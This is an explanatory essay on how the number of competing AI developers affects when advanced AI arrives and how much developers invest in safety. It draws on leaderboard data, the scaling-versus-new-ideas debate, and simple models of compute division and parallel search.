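# How the number of competing AI developers affects AI timelines and alignment

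## Who is competing to build advanced AI, and what does counting them tell us?

A handful of companies in the United States and China are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about the effects of this competition, mainly about whether another developer makes advanced AI arrive sooner and whether it makes the resulting systems less safe.

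A timeline is a prediction of when someone will first build advanced AI, given as an expected date or a probability distribution over dates. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose timelines run early. According to Globaia, which publishes data visualisations, the group's six authors in November 2026 gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI at least as good as the best human experts at almost every cognitive task would exist before 2028. This forecast was conditional on no one deliberately slowing development, so it already includes a guess about how the competitors will behave.

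The second question concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. Safety is broader than alignment because it also covers security, since someone who steals a well-aligned system can still use it to do harm.

Safety investment is the money, staff, time and compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that a developer gives to alignment, testing and security instead of capability. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that responsible development includes being willing to delay a release, or to abandon a project that fails a high bar of safety. Figures for how much developers devote to safety are rare. Anthropic published one for a single week of July 2026, when 6% of its research compute went to safety,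 according to Globaia. The company counted work as capability if it helped capability and safety equally, so the share is an underestimate, and one week cannot show a trend.

A developer with a close rival has more reason to skip safety testing than one with no rivals, even if the testing requires the same staff and chips. Suppose that another month of testing would lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. A developer with no rivals weighs that reduction against a month of lost revenue. A developer with a close rival must also count the chance that the rival builds advanced AI first during that month, multiplied by the value of being first.

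Askell and colleagues describe three ways this can be corrected in ordinary markets: customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators set standards. They expect all three to work less well for AI, partly because buyers cannot inspect a complex model for safety, just as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, and a company that does not pay for that harm has too little reason to prevent it.

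### The field at the end of 2026

DeepMind began in 2010 and became part of Google in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015, Anthropic in 2021, and xAI and DeepSeek in 2023.

A frontier developer is one whose best model is the most capable in existence or within a few months of it. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, covers five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch believes these five had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, though it acknowledges knowing the American industry better than others. It also treats the leading Chinese developers as globally competitive in capability despite their smaller resources.

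To compare models, Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so dividing the gap between two models by 14 gives a rough idea of how many years one is behind the other. The table does this for each main developer's best model, using scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026.

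| Developer | Country | Best model (2026 release) | Score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 161.0 | under 1 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark (April) | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max (May) | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.7 | 7 |
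| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 (April) | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April) | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta (April) | 148.9 | 11 |

The months are approximate because Epoch's margin of error on a single model spans roughly ten points, and the ranges for first-placed GPT-5.5 Pro and third-placed Gemini 3.1 Pro overlap. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new tests come in. Its later list of record-holders puts Claude Fable 5 slightly above GPT-5.5 Pro, so the leader in June 2026 depends on which edition is used.

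The lead has changed often since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which had held the top score for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Epoch counts models, so a company that improves on its own record adds to the total, and any increase qualifies, however small. The total therefore doesn't mean that 17 companies overtook one another. Epoch's list of record-holders has nine models from June 2025 to June 2026, which makes eight changes of record-holder. In five of the eight, one OpenAI model replaced another, and in one of those five, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points.

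Globaia more recently used Epoch's data to count only the times the record passed from one company to another, and found 12 between March 2023 and November 2026. That is about one every four months, or one every little under three months if we exclude GPT-4's initial year in the lead. This count is a better measure of competition, and it still shows that no company stays ahead for long.

The autumn of 2026 was particularly crowded with releases. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). By 26 November, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174, according to a newsletter comparison of the two companies (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). The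 top score had risen eight points in about ten weeks, far faster than the earlier pace of 14 points a year. If the faster pace lasts, a given gap in points will mean a shorter delay than the table suggests.

Who leads also depends on the yardstick:

- On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.
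- On GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it poor at software engineering.
- On Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in the week to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

The Arena gaps are small in practical terms. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 1488. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini about 56% of the time. The same site's report from the previous week, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), lists no OpenAI model in Arena's overall top ten, although OpenAI was at or near the top of Epoch's index all autumn.

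Companies outside the leading pair can also join the leaders within months. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies. By November Google had reached the top of the same index, before Anthropic displaced it.

### Why the number alone misleads

The number of frontier developers is two if the test is a share of first place on Epoch's index, five if it is having the most compute, and nine if it is having a model within a year of the best. All three counts are valid, so anyone arguing that "more developers" cause some effect has to specify which kind they mean.

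The count also depends on whether we count companies, countries or research teams. The table lists nine companies, but they come from only two countries. If the American government merged its five companies into a single national project, the number of developers would fall from nine to five, but competition between the two countries might intensify. A single company can also have several teams. Google had two large AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023. Such teams can pursue different ideas, but they add little competition because they have the same owner, who can tell both to slow down and who profits whichever succeeds. Competing companies also sometimes do business with each other. For example, Google's cloud business sells access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

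Then there is size. Economists often adjust for it by squaring each firm's share of the market, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the market share of firm $i$. If two firms each hold half the market, the measure equals 2. If one firm holds 75% and five others hold 5% each, it equals about 1.7. By this measure the field of six is more concentrated than the field of two, whereas simply counting firms would suggest the opposite.

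For AI, the relevant shares might be of compute, research staff or revenue, and they are very unequal. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

A developer's size doesn't show how close it is to the frontier. The Chinese developers are small by revenue, yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that since January the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by only four months. Chinese developers made the strongest open-weight models in the table. Large developers don't always lead, either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used less than a quarter of the world's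 AI compute. Google and Meta had very large numbers of chips, but neither led Epoch's index in the first half of 2026.

How carefully the leading developer behaves probably depends more on how close its rivals are than on how many it has. Askell and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on research races, note that the larger the gap between first and second place, the less reason the leader has to trade safety for speed. A leader could spend three months on testing and stay ahead if its lead were a year, but not if it were three weeks. Two evenly matched developers may therefore race harder than a field of six in which one is far ahead. The argument covers only the leader, however, and a company in second place may reason differently.

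Even developers do not know how far apart they are. Public rankings include only the models companies choose to release or submit for testing, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that the leading companies were holding back systems they considered too sensitive for the public. A company that appears to be three months ahead may be level with a rival's unreleased model, or much further ahead than outsiders suspect.

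Finally, a count of developers doesn't show how much they would gain by arriving first rather than second. If arriving second is nearly as good, even many evenly matched developers have little reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of going first, such as secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce chips and talent. But they concede that latecomers can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages are often larger. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which going first has at least a moderate advantage.

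It is unclear whether the race has a finish line. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed in October 2026 that none of the four companies had defined what winning would mean. The record since 2024 looks much more like a perpetual race, in which the aim is to stay in front, than one with an end. So far, a lead of a few weeks or months has not let any developer shut the others out.

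The history of the rankings is some evidence against a large advantage to being first, but only for today's kind of model. If advanced AI could do most of the work of building its successor, a small lead might widen instead of closing. Developers who expect this have reason to treat a lead of a few weeks as decisive.

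## Will scaling present methods reach advanced AI, or are new ideas needed?

AI companies compete both by buying more compute and by looking for better ideas, and researchers disagree about whether advanced AI can be reached without new ideas. Some think that putting more compute, data and money into known methods will be enough, while others think a breakthrough is also needed. The answer affects how the number of developers would change timelines, because splitting the world's chips among more companies could slow scaling, while having more teams with different ideas about what to try could speed up discovery.

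### What a scaling law predicts

The leading systems grew out of large language models. In pre-training, the first stage of building one, the developer has the model guess the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and corrects it after each guess. Researchers call the average error that remains the loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs of different sizes, that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

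$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{b}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of adjustable numbers in the model and $D$ the number of tokens of text. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit, and $E$ is the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. If it chooses well, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above $E$. The gains are predictable, but each one takes ten times as much compute as the last.

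Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat scaling laws as the basic model of pre-training. They add that developers have published very little about the equivalent laws for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. This is a large gap because reinforcement learning now uses a lot of compute.

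Lower loss is useful only if it makes models more skilled, so we also need to know how skills improve with compute. An estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, based on Epoch AI's data, implies that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute.

In a rough calculation, that slope implies a gain of 17 points a year, reasonably close to the observed 14. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so that developers need a third as much compute to reach the same level. Together, these give growth of about 13.5 times a year in "effective compute", with about ten of the 17 points coming from compute and seven from efficiency. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because researchers usually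 estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement compute leaves unexplained.

The calculation also shows that "scaling" has always meant more than adding compute. Better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of about 700. People who expect scaling to be enough usually assume that small improvements of this kind will continue.

Scaling laws don't specify what level of capability counts as advanced AI. If advanced AI corresponds to a score of 200 on Epoch's index, progress at the usual pace would get there from November's score of 174 in a little under two years. If it corresponds to 250, that would take more than five years. Both thresholds are invented, and no one knows how to determine the right one, so two people can accept the same curve and still disagree by years about when advanced AI will arrive.

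### Why the scaling view gives no fixed date

Even an agreed compute threshold would give a date only if compute kept growing at a known rate. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the doubling time of the world's stock of AI compute since 2022 at seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. At that rate, the stock would grow almost 400-fold in five years. Spending can rise more slowly than compute because chips deliver more computing power per dollar over time, but it still has to rise a lot.

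The money for scaling comes mostly from investors who expect future revenue, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and those investors can change their minds. Power supply and local opposition also limit scaling. Their paper cites a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Halperin, one of the paper's co-authors, says that in the longer run the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for AI research on this scale, which he calls running "out of GDP".

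Slower growth in compute might also reduce the benefit from new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been faster for large models than for small ones, at about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. Some improvements apparently help only with enough compute. If so, a developer whose compute stopped growing could not rely on efficiency to keep improving at its old rate. A more hopeful explanation is that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were planning for it, and would have found different ones if chips had been scarce.

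### The case that an idea is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has the most sweeping objection to scaling present methods. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI, because he considers large language models a dead end. He repeated the point at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026 (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). His alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, builds an internal representation of its surroundings and is designed to predict how they will change, rather than the next word.

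LeCun's reason is partly arithmetic, as IT之家 reported on 30 November. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, delivering roughly 100 terabytes in that time. A small child has therefore taken in about as much raw data by sight alone as the largest models get from text, and LeCun concludes that training on text will never produce human-level AI.

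The calculation shows that text is a small part of the available data, but not that the rest is necessary. People blind from birth miss almost all of those 100 terabytes and reason as well as anyone else, and much of what the eye sends repeats from one moment to the next. A supporter of scaling could also accept the whole argument and reply that developers should train on more video. LeCun's case would then depend on his further claim that present architectures would learn the wrong things from video, which the calculation does not test.

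Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), makes a narrower argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI had an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because they knew that more compute and data would give them something. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he thought the field was going back to research "just with big computers". He also said there were now more companies than ideas because everyone had copied the same approach.

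Sutskever thinks the most basic weakness of models is that they generalise far worse than people, needing much more data to learn a skill and applying it less reliably. He accepts that evolution gave humans a head start in sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from few examples. He infers that humans use some better principle of learning, which a machine could also use. He would not describe his own ideas about it, so outsiders cannot judge how close he is.

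Sutskever also thinks that finding such a principle takes less compute than building the best product. No experiment behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, took more than 64 of the chips available in 2017. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after others had tested it at larger and larger scales, and that a company with fifty ideas and few chips might not recognise the good one. Sutskever agreed about the history but maintained that SSI had enough compute to prove its approach.

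Sutskever has since moved toward scaling. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 SSI announced an investment from Nvidia that would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote. SSI has no product to support this claim, but the statement does clarify Sutskever's view that a company should find the idea before scaling it.

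Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a middle position in December 2025. He wanted to push scaling as far as it would go and thought it would be at least a key component of the final system, but he also expected one or two more breakthroughs to be necessary. Academics were more doubtful. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a panel report published in March 2025. About three-quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for something close to advanced AI. Those answers are now old, and "current approaches" could mean anything from pre-training alone to everything the big companies do.

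Most of the prominent people in this debate have money at stake. LeCun and Sutskever run companies whose value depends on the leading developers having missed a needed idea, while those developers have raised enormous sums on the assumption that scaling their present methods will be enough.

### What the results of 2025 and 2026 show

Results since the survey have favored scaling more than its critics expected. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Stanford HAI (2026) notes more generally that tests designed to stay difficult for years now last months.

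Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can often check the answer, which lets developers train on it almost without limit. ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on Sutskever's complaint. It tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. The best score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that manages a model's memory and actions. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI, so the 37-point gain came from the harness and required no further training. This makes it hard to argue that systems built this way cannot cope with novelty. It does not show that they learn as efficiently as people, since a model can succeed after practising on far more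 puzzles than any human has seen.

METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, uses a different measure. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic quotes METR as saying that this is at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks, so the measure is now of little use for the most capable models. An employer would also expect a skilled person to succeed far more than half the time.

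Reasoning training may be the most instructive case. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. This was a new idea, and Sutskever remarked that it did not require especially large amounts of compute. Rivals soon adopted the method and scaled it up. People who said in 2023 that bigger versions of GPT-4 would not be enough can therefore claim to have been right, as can those who said that the companies doing the scaling would keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning training probably explains part of this acceleration, although it began some months before o1 was released.

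The example makes the two views less sharply opposed. If a missing idea is about as large as reasoning training, existing companies may find it through their normal work, and the trend in Epoch's index will barely change. If it is as large as the one LeCun has in mind, progress could still stall after a long run of good scores. All these tests consist of tasks that someone could specify and grade, so a model could lack an ability that is hard to grade, such as choosing which problem deserves five years of work, without scoring lower on any of them.

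In June 2026, Anthropic considered whether progress might stall and thought it unlikely because it saw no flattening in the curves, The Decoder reported. This is only modestly reassuring, because growth that will eventually level off looks much like growth that will not, until it is well advanced.

### When compute produces the ideas

AI systems are doing more of the research that could produce new ideas, which weakens the dispute's assumption that people supply the ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to an index the company published in September 2026, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the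 ratings, so the upward trend is more believable than the exact figure.

OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the company's median researcher spending almost nothing per day on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 per day by late August. The chart measures only spending, and it is harder to establish what OpenAI gained from it.

One attempt to measure the output uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% had taken human contributors about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the improved version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. METR published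 this in July, before stronger models came out in the autumn. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. With these agents, more compute produces a burst of easy improvements, after which progress depends on people again.

A stronger version of the idea is a feedback loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

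$$r \times e \times s > 1$$

The first, $r$, is the return to research. It is set at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, each time efficiency doubles, further improvements become so much harder that researchers must double their effort to keep up the pace. The last, $s$, is the slope from earlier, 6.5 index points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The unknown, $e$, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point. Given the other two values, $e$ must exceed about 0.15. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, a doubling of efficiency roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to offset the greater difficulty.

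The authors estimate the actual value from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. That is below the threshold, even using a survey figure that the authors think is probably too high.

The average may hide a recent rise, though. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The authors expect that the true value is increasing and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is too weak to exclude a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure suggests that the loop was probably not self-sustaining by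 mid-2026, but it is very little evidence about 2027.

AI is likely to be best at research where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making a known algorithm run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think it may be much worse at finding, for example, a method that lets models learn efficiently in new surroundings. If so, automated research could greatly accelerate scaling without finding Sutskever's missing principle. But they also think a system built only to improve test scores could discover such a method along the way.

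Experiments also need chips. The paper cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and only 10% on the final training of products. If new ideas depend this heavily on compute, a thousand AI systems doing research would spend much of their time waiting for hardware.

Forecasters who agree on most of these facts still reach different dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on 27 November. Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that, within three years, AI would improve its own software so quickly on a fixed stock of chips that years of progress took months. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of such rapid self-improvement above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI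 research in 2027. He accepts that today's models learn inefficiently, but expects automated researchers to fix that, using compute to find any missing breakthrough. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies that much confidence in AI's ability to speed up its own progress.

### Two ways to model the arrival date

Models of competition need both routes in a simple form. For scaling, the simplest is a threshold. Suppose that advanced AI needs $M$ times today's effective compute, and that effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The waiting time in years is

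$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}$$

If $M$ is 1,000 and $g$ is the 13.5 estimated above, the wait is about 2.7 years. If training compute stopped growing and only efficiency continued to triple, the wait would be 6.3 years, or longer if efficiency also depends on scale. Because the wait grows with the logarithm of $M$, even a very large error in $M$ has a moderate effect. Raising $M$ from a thousand to a million only doubles the wait. The date is uncertain because we don't know where the threshold lies or how fast compute will grow.

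A breakthrough is different because it arrives at random. The usual tool is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a discovery happens if it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after $t$ years is

$$P(\text{no discovery by } t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the discovery rate $\lambda$ is 0.2 a year, the average wait for a discovery is five years, but there is a 50% chance that it comes within three and a half years and a 14% chance that it takes more than ten. If advanced AI needs two such discoveries, one after the other, the average wait is ten years. Automated research would make $\lambda$ rise as compute grows, so scaling and new ideas may not be independent routes to advanced AI.

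If advanced AI needs both enough compute and a discovery, as Hassabis suggested, it arrives only once both are in place. Until the discovery is made, more chips would bring advanced AI closer only if they helped someone make it.

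## How does the number of developers change the arrival date?

More developers can delay advanced AI by dividing the available chips among them, or bring it forward by searching a wider range of ideas. Simple formulas give the size of both effects, but they don't determine whether a new developer adds resources or takes them from others, or whether it tries anything the others would not have tried.

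### When compute is enough

Take the threshold model from the previous section, and suppose that the industry's total compute doubles every $D$ months. A single merged project that owned all the chips would arrive when the total reached the threshold. If $n$ equal developers share the same total, each has only $1/n$ of it, so the total must grow to $n$ times the threshold before any of them arrives. That takes $\log_2 n$ more doublings:

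$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 n$$

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months. If the industry's total grows at that rate, two developers arrive six months later than a merged project, four arrive a year later and sixteen arrive two years later. The first few rivals cause most of the delay. Going from one developer to two adds six months, while going from nine to ten adds less than one month.

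New developers may also attract money that would not otherwise have gone into chips. If their entry multiplies the industry's total compute by $k$, the delay becomes $D \log_2(n/k)$. If four developers together own twice as much compute as a merged project would have, the delay is six months instead of a year. If each of the four owns as much as the merged project would have, there is no delay. In the short run, however, the supply of chips and electricity limits $k$.

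Real developers are unequal in size, and on this route only the largest one's share matters. If it holds a share $s$ of the total, the delay relative to a merged project is $D \log_2(1/s)$. The delay would be two and a half months with six companies if one of them holds 75%, and six months with two equal companies. An entrant that takes chips only from small companies doesn't change the date.

The threshold formula probably overstates the delay if the split comes late, because developers keep the progress they have already made. In his scenario, Gan assumes, rather than estimates, an 18-month "takeoff period" that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving a developer's research compute at the start of this period delays the end by 4.1 months, compared with six in the threshold formula. Cutting it to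 a quarter, as an equal split among four developers would, delays the end by 8.6 months instead of a year. Gan does not make this split himself, since each lab in his model has its own compute.

### When an idea is missing

For one developer with a constant hazard rate $h$, the chance of no discovery after $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$, as before. For $n$ developers whose searches are independent, the chance that all of them have found nothing is the product of $n$ such terms, or $e^{-nht}$. This is the same curve with a hazard rate of $nh$, so the expected wait is

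$$\frac{1}{nh}$$

If each developer has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, one developer takes ten years on average and five take two years. The chance that the search lasts more than five years falls from 61% with one developer to 8% with five. A sixth developer would shorten the average wait by only four months.

All of this assumes that developers search independently, which they don't when they copy each other's approach. If five companies follow only two approaches, and companies with the same approach run the same experiments, the expected wait is five years, the same as for two companies. Sutskever's complaint that there are more companies than ideas implies that the number of independent searches is well below the number of developers.

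Even companies with different approaches repeat some of each other's work, especially failed experiments that nobody publishes. Growth economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. They usually model the rate of discovery as proportional to $E^{\lambda}$, where $E$ is total research effort. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles that rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes $\lambda = 3/4$ from earlier work on the whole economy. With that value, five times the effort produces discoveries only 3.3 times as fast, and the ten-year wait falls to three years instead of two.

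That value is very uncertain, because it is hard to tell whether research slows down because researchers duplicate each other's work or because the remaining ideas are harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an estimate of 1.40, which implies that extra researchers make each other more productive rather than less. At that value, five times the effort would cut the wait to about one year.

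Duplication may also affect whether automated research can keep accelerating. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research accelerates only if its returns, multiplied by $\lambda$, exceed the rate at which ideas become harder to find. If competition lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.75, returns would have to be a third higher to meet this condition.

### Does a merger lose the extra searches?

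A new developer may simply hire researchers away from existing ones. To see what happens when total effort is fixed, we need to know whether the waste occurs within companies or between them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts it within companies by applying $\lambda$ to each firm's own effort. If $n$ firms split the effort equally and never repeat each other's work, their combined rate of discovery is proportional to

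$$n \left(\frac{E}{n}\right)^{\lambda} = n^{1-\lambda} E^{\lambda}$$

Four companies make discoveries 41% faster than a merged project with the same total staff if $\lambda = 0.75$, because fewer people crowd around each problem, but 43% more slowly if $\lambda = 1.40$. If the waste is instead between companies, for example because secrecy makes them repeat each other's failures, merging them should help. The figure of 3/4 for the whole economy covers both kinds of waste, so we can't use it to determine whether merging would speed up discoveries.

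A merged project could also fund several independent teams. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, describe a case in which an industry runs the same number of research projects however many firms it has. Each firm can run several projects, and if two firms succeed, competition between them passes the whole benefit to customers. An extra project therefore earns nothing if a rival's project succeeds, and it adds nothing if another of the firm's own projects does. It pays only if every other project fails, so the incentive to add one doesn't depend on how the others are divided among firms.

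For AI, this would require the managers of a merged project to keep funding teams whose ideas they thought were wrong, whereas a separate company only has to convince some investors. This seems to be the best reason to expect a merger to reduce the number of ideas researchers try, but it assumes that managers would stop funding those teams, and a well-run project might keep funding them.

### When advanced AI needs both

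If advanced AI needs both enough compute and a new idea, it arrives when the later of the two becomes available. In an illustrative example, a merged project would cross the compute threshold in year 3. Total compute doubles every six months and does not depend on the number of developers. Each developer finds the idea at a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, regardless of how much compute it has.

Let $c$ be the date when $n$ equal developers cross the threshold, and let $m = 1/(nh)$ be the average length of the search. The chance that nobody has found the idea by the threshold date is $e^{-c/m}$. If nobody has, the remaining wait still averages $m$, because a constant hazard rate takes no account of the time already spent. The expected arrival date is therefore

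$$c + m e^{-c/m}$$

| Developers | Arrival if the idea is already known (year) | Average search (years) | Chance that nobody has the idea at the threshold | Expected arrival if the idea is missing (year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 10 | 74% | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 20% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 3% | 4.5 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 0.6 | under 0.1% | 5.0 |

If the idea is already known, every extra developer delays arrival. If it is missing, the second developer brings arrival forward by more than four years, but going from eight developers to sixteen delays it by about six months. Arrival requires both the idea and enough compute, so whichever comes later sets the date. Extra developers speed up the search for the idea, but they also divide the chips, so each developer takes longer to get enough compute. A single developer will probably still be searching when it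 has enough compute, so a second searcher makes arrival much earlier. Eight developers will almost certainly have found the idea by then, so adding another eight would mostly just divide the chips further.

Arrival is earliest with five developers, at about 4.4 years, but the number of developers that gives the earliest arrival depends on how quickly each one finds the idea. If each developer found it at a rate of 1 a year instead of 0.1, even a second developer would delay arrival, from 3.05 years to 3.5.

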